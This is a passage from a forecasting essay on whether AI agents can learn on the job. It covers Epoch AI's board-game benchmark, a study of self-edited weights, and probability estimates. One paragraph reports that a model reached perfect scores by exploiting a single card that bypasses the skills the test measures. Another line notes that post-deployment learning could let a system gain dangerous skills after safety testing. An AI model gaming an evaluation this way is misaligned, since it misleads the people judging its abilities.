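These results are a baseline for spring 2026, and much better models have come out since. Asawa and colleagues didn't test methods that update a model's weights. The formula's maximum is the best possible score, which a person might not reach either.

Epoch AI's more recent *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which agents play an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play the part used in the test. An agent normally plays it ten times, and its result is the better of its last two scores, measured out of 21 objectives. When the record of earlier play gets too long, software summarises it, so the agent has to write down specific details to keep them.

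In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that AI agents did not improve over 30 playthroughs. An expert scored 20. The main tactical skill is to avoid losing cards to "fatigue", which ends the day early. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round, random play lost 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. The agents also kept choosing much the same deck of cards, although the obvious use of practice games was to try others. They completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives when given a strategy guide by an experienced player, so they could make some use of good notes that they couldn't write themselves.

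Epoch AI measures learning by comparing an agent's score after practice with its score when it plays only the two games that count. The models' weights stayed the same between games. In July the difference was about zero or negative, but by October it was 2 to 3 objectives for several leading models and 5 for Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting. Epoch AI also observed that more capable models took better notes.

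The best scores had risen even faster, partly for a reason that has little to do with general learning. Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen of Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. The card let players skip most of the tactics that the test was meant to measure, so Epoch AI's later ban was reasonable even though a model had already passed the test. Epoch AI plans to keep running the test both with and without the card.

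An outside audit found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were filled with anecdotes instead of strategies. Epoch AI decided not to make the agents clean up their notes, because knowing when to do so is part of the skill. It agrees that the test probably understates what models could learn with more help. But it also found that agents improved little more with 18 playthroughs than with 10, although people can keep improving at this game for dozens of playthroughs.

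Changing the weights themselves is at an earlier stage. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights and gained 6.6 percentage points on problems it had not seen. Its score kept rising over eight sessions. Smaller models failed, which suggests that scale helps here too. But a year at work would involve far more than eight sessions, and doing better on new problems is different from remembering what a particular customer wanted.

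### How it compares with the earlier gaps

Multistep reasoning and adversarial robustness are the most useful comparisons because the first gap closed in about five years and the second is still open after thirteen.

| Feature | Multistep reasoning | Adversarial robustness | Learning after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only recently |
| Plentiful training signal | Millions of checkable answers | Attacks are easy to generate, but only of known kinds | In games and software, much less in office jobs |
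| Commercial demand | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Fixed test | Yes | No, attackers adapt | Partly, since jobs change |
| Tolerance of error | High, with several attempts | Almost none | High at first, but errors in memory can build up |

A measurable target isn't enough to close a gap, since robustness has always had one and remains open. Demand and tolerance of error both make this gap more likely to close. A company would pay for an agent that improves with experience even if it sometimes forgot things, and no attacker is searching for what it has forgotten.

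The training signal is the main difficulty. A developer needs only one answer per attempt to train a model on MATH, but has to reward improvement over a whole series of attempts to train a model to learn. A single training example in Earthborne Rangers might therefore be ten complete games. In an office, the series might last months, and the only feedback might be a manager's annual review. Simulated jobs could make this much quicker, if what a model learns from them carries over to real jobs.

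Safety concerns could also slow deployment. Epoch AI points out that a system able to learn new skills could learn dangerous ones after its developer has finished testing it. A cautious developer might therefore delay using a method that works.

### Two reference classes and two starting dates

The seven gaps declared since 2013 are one reasonable comparison. Another is a set of older complaints about how neural networks learn. The gap in training several layers lasted from 1969 to 1986, and the gap in combining familiar parts in new ways lasted from 1988 to 2023, if success on a test counts as closing it. Three complaints are still open: Marcus's 1997 complaint that rules fail outside the training range, adversarial examples from 2013, and the total amount of data needed, from 2018. These five gaps were open for a combined 102 years and two closed, a rate of about 2% a year.

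The starting date is also debatable. McCloskey and Cohen described forgetting in 1989, but few people treated learning on the job as the main thing missing from language models before 2025.

| Basis for the estimate | Closes within 2 years | Closes within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Seven recent gaps, lenient rule | 29% | 64% |
| Seven recent gaps, strict rule | 0% | 20% |
| Five older complaints | 4% | 9% |
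| Lindy's law, counting from 2025 | 67% | 83% |
| Lindy's law, counting from 1989 | 5% | 12% |

The zero means only that no gap in the sample met the strict rule that quickly. Lindy's law gives especially unstable estimates for a young gap. Measuring the gap's age as eighteen months, counted from June 2025, instead of one calendar year lowers the estimate from 67% to 57%.

Most of the spread comes from asking different questions. The 1989 problem was how to change a network's weights without destroying what it had already stored. The 2025 complaint was that AI doesn't get better at its job, and good notes might fix that without solving the older problem. The long history includes decades when researchers had very little computing power and no commercial reason to hurry, so it probably makes the gap look harder to close than it now is.

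The recent gaps are the better guide to whether AI will learn on the job, but they still need adjusting. In about three months, models went from learning nothing in Earthborne Rangers to gaining several objectives, so 29% seems much too low for a success on a test like that. Roughly 70% is reasonable for matching people's improvement over ten playthroughs by the end of 2028, provided Epoch AI measures both in the same way. Its current learning scores compare people's last two games with their first two, but compare agents with separate runs that had no practice. For closure under the strict rule by the end of 2031, about 40% is reasonable. This is twice the rate for the recent gaps because demand and progress are both strong, but below even odds because real jobs provide so little feedback. Both estimates are judgements, and a careful forecaster could differ from either by 20 points.

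### Will existing methods be enough?

People who expect existing methods to suffice can point out that developers already update models without erasing earlier learning, by retraining them on a mixture of old and new data. This is replay on a huge scale. Doing it every night for one company's agent would be expensive, but they can argue that lowering the cost is an engineering problem. In the meantime, the agent could store new facts in notes.

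The history of multistep reasoning also supports them, since a new way of training closed that gap without a new design. Training on long series of tasks might similarly get models into the habit of trying new strategies and keeping useful notes. Software outside the model can make a large difference, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Smaller changes can also add up. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, entrants cut the time by a factor of 15 with 21 separate improvements, none of which was a new kind of system.

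The best argument for a new design is that much of what people learn at work doesn't fit in notes. After a year on a large software project, an engineer knows thousands of details that depend on one another and appear nowhere on the internet. A model has to fit them into its prompt and work out the connections again each time, and models still lose track of changes in long prompts. Sceptics compare such a model to a brilliant person who can't form new memories and relies on a notebook.

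Sceptics also suspect that training extends how long a model keeps improving without teaching it a general skill. One model might improve over ten games and its successor over twenty, each at a much higher training cost, but neither would keep improving indefinitely as people do. Epoch AI's finding that going from 10 playthroughs to 18 added little fits this view, but it comes from only one game, and some of the runs used models that hardly learned at all.

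Continual learning may not be the only remaining gap. One sceptical list adds planning at several levels of detail, learning from video, learning from little data, generalisation and reliability, all said to need discoveries whose timing nobody can predict. Language models' record on reliability and unfamiliar puzzles is hard to reconcile with the claim that they have made no progress on any of these. But having more gaps to close does lengthen the wait. If each of the six had an independent 64% chance of closing within five years, the chance that all would close is 0.64⁶, or about 7%. If they all depended on the same advances, it could be as high as 64%. The earlier gaps closed at around the same time, which suggests that the actual chance is well above 7%.

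However, a forecast of long timelines doesn't have to assume that AI needs a new design. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years for AI to automate all remote work, with about a 30% chance within ten, and didn't list continual learning as an obstacle. Erdil estimated that people earn about $20 trillion a year from remote work. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years at its past growth rate, but he expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000. He also argued that AI would need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced, partly because it learns less from each example. Someone could therefore expect agents to learn on the job by 2030 and still accept most of his argument.

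### Evidence to look for by the end of 2028

People who expect existing methods to work should become less confident if new models still stop improving after about ten playthroughs, or lose their gains whenever the rules change. Higher first-game scores shouldn't reassure them, because those scores also rose before July 2026, while models weren't learning from practice.

People who expect a new design to be necessary should change their minds if an ordinary transformer keeps improving over 50 playthroughs of several unfamiliar games, using notes or routine weight updates. Self-editing should be taken more seriously if someone extends it from eight sessions to several hundred and the model still passes tests of its old skills. If progress comes only after researchers replace the transformer, the sceptics will have been right that a new design was needed, even if progress comes sooner than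 they expected.

A trial in a real workplace would be the best evidence for both sides. A company could give one copy of a model six months of work with its memory on, then compare it with a fresh copy on the same new tasks. The graders wouldn't be told which copy was which. The company could also grade a new employee's work at the start and after six months. No model in Hong's test met Epoch AI's standard for employees, but many new employees don't meet it in their first week either. Only a trial lasting months can show whether a model would meet it with experience. Revenue from AI chips is the figure to watch for Erdil's forecast. If it is still growing as fast in 2028 as it was when he wrote, he should move his dates forward, whatever happens in the games.
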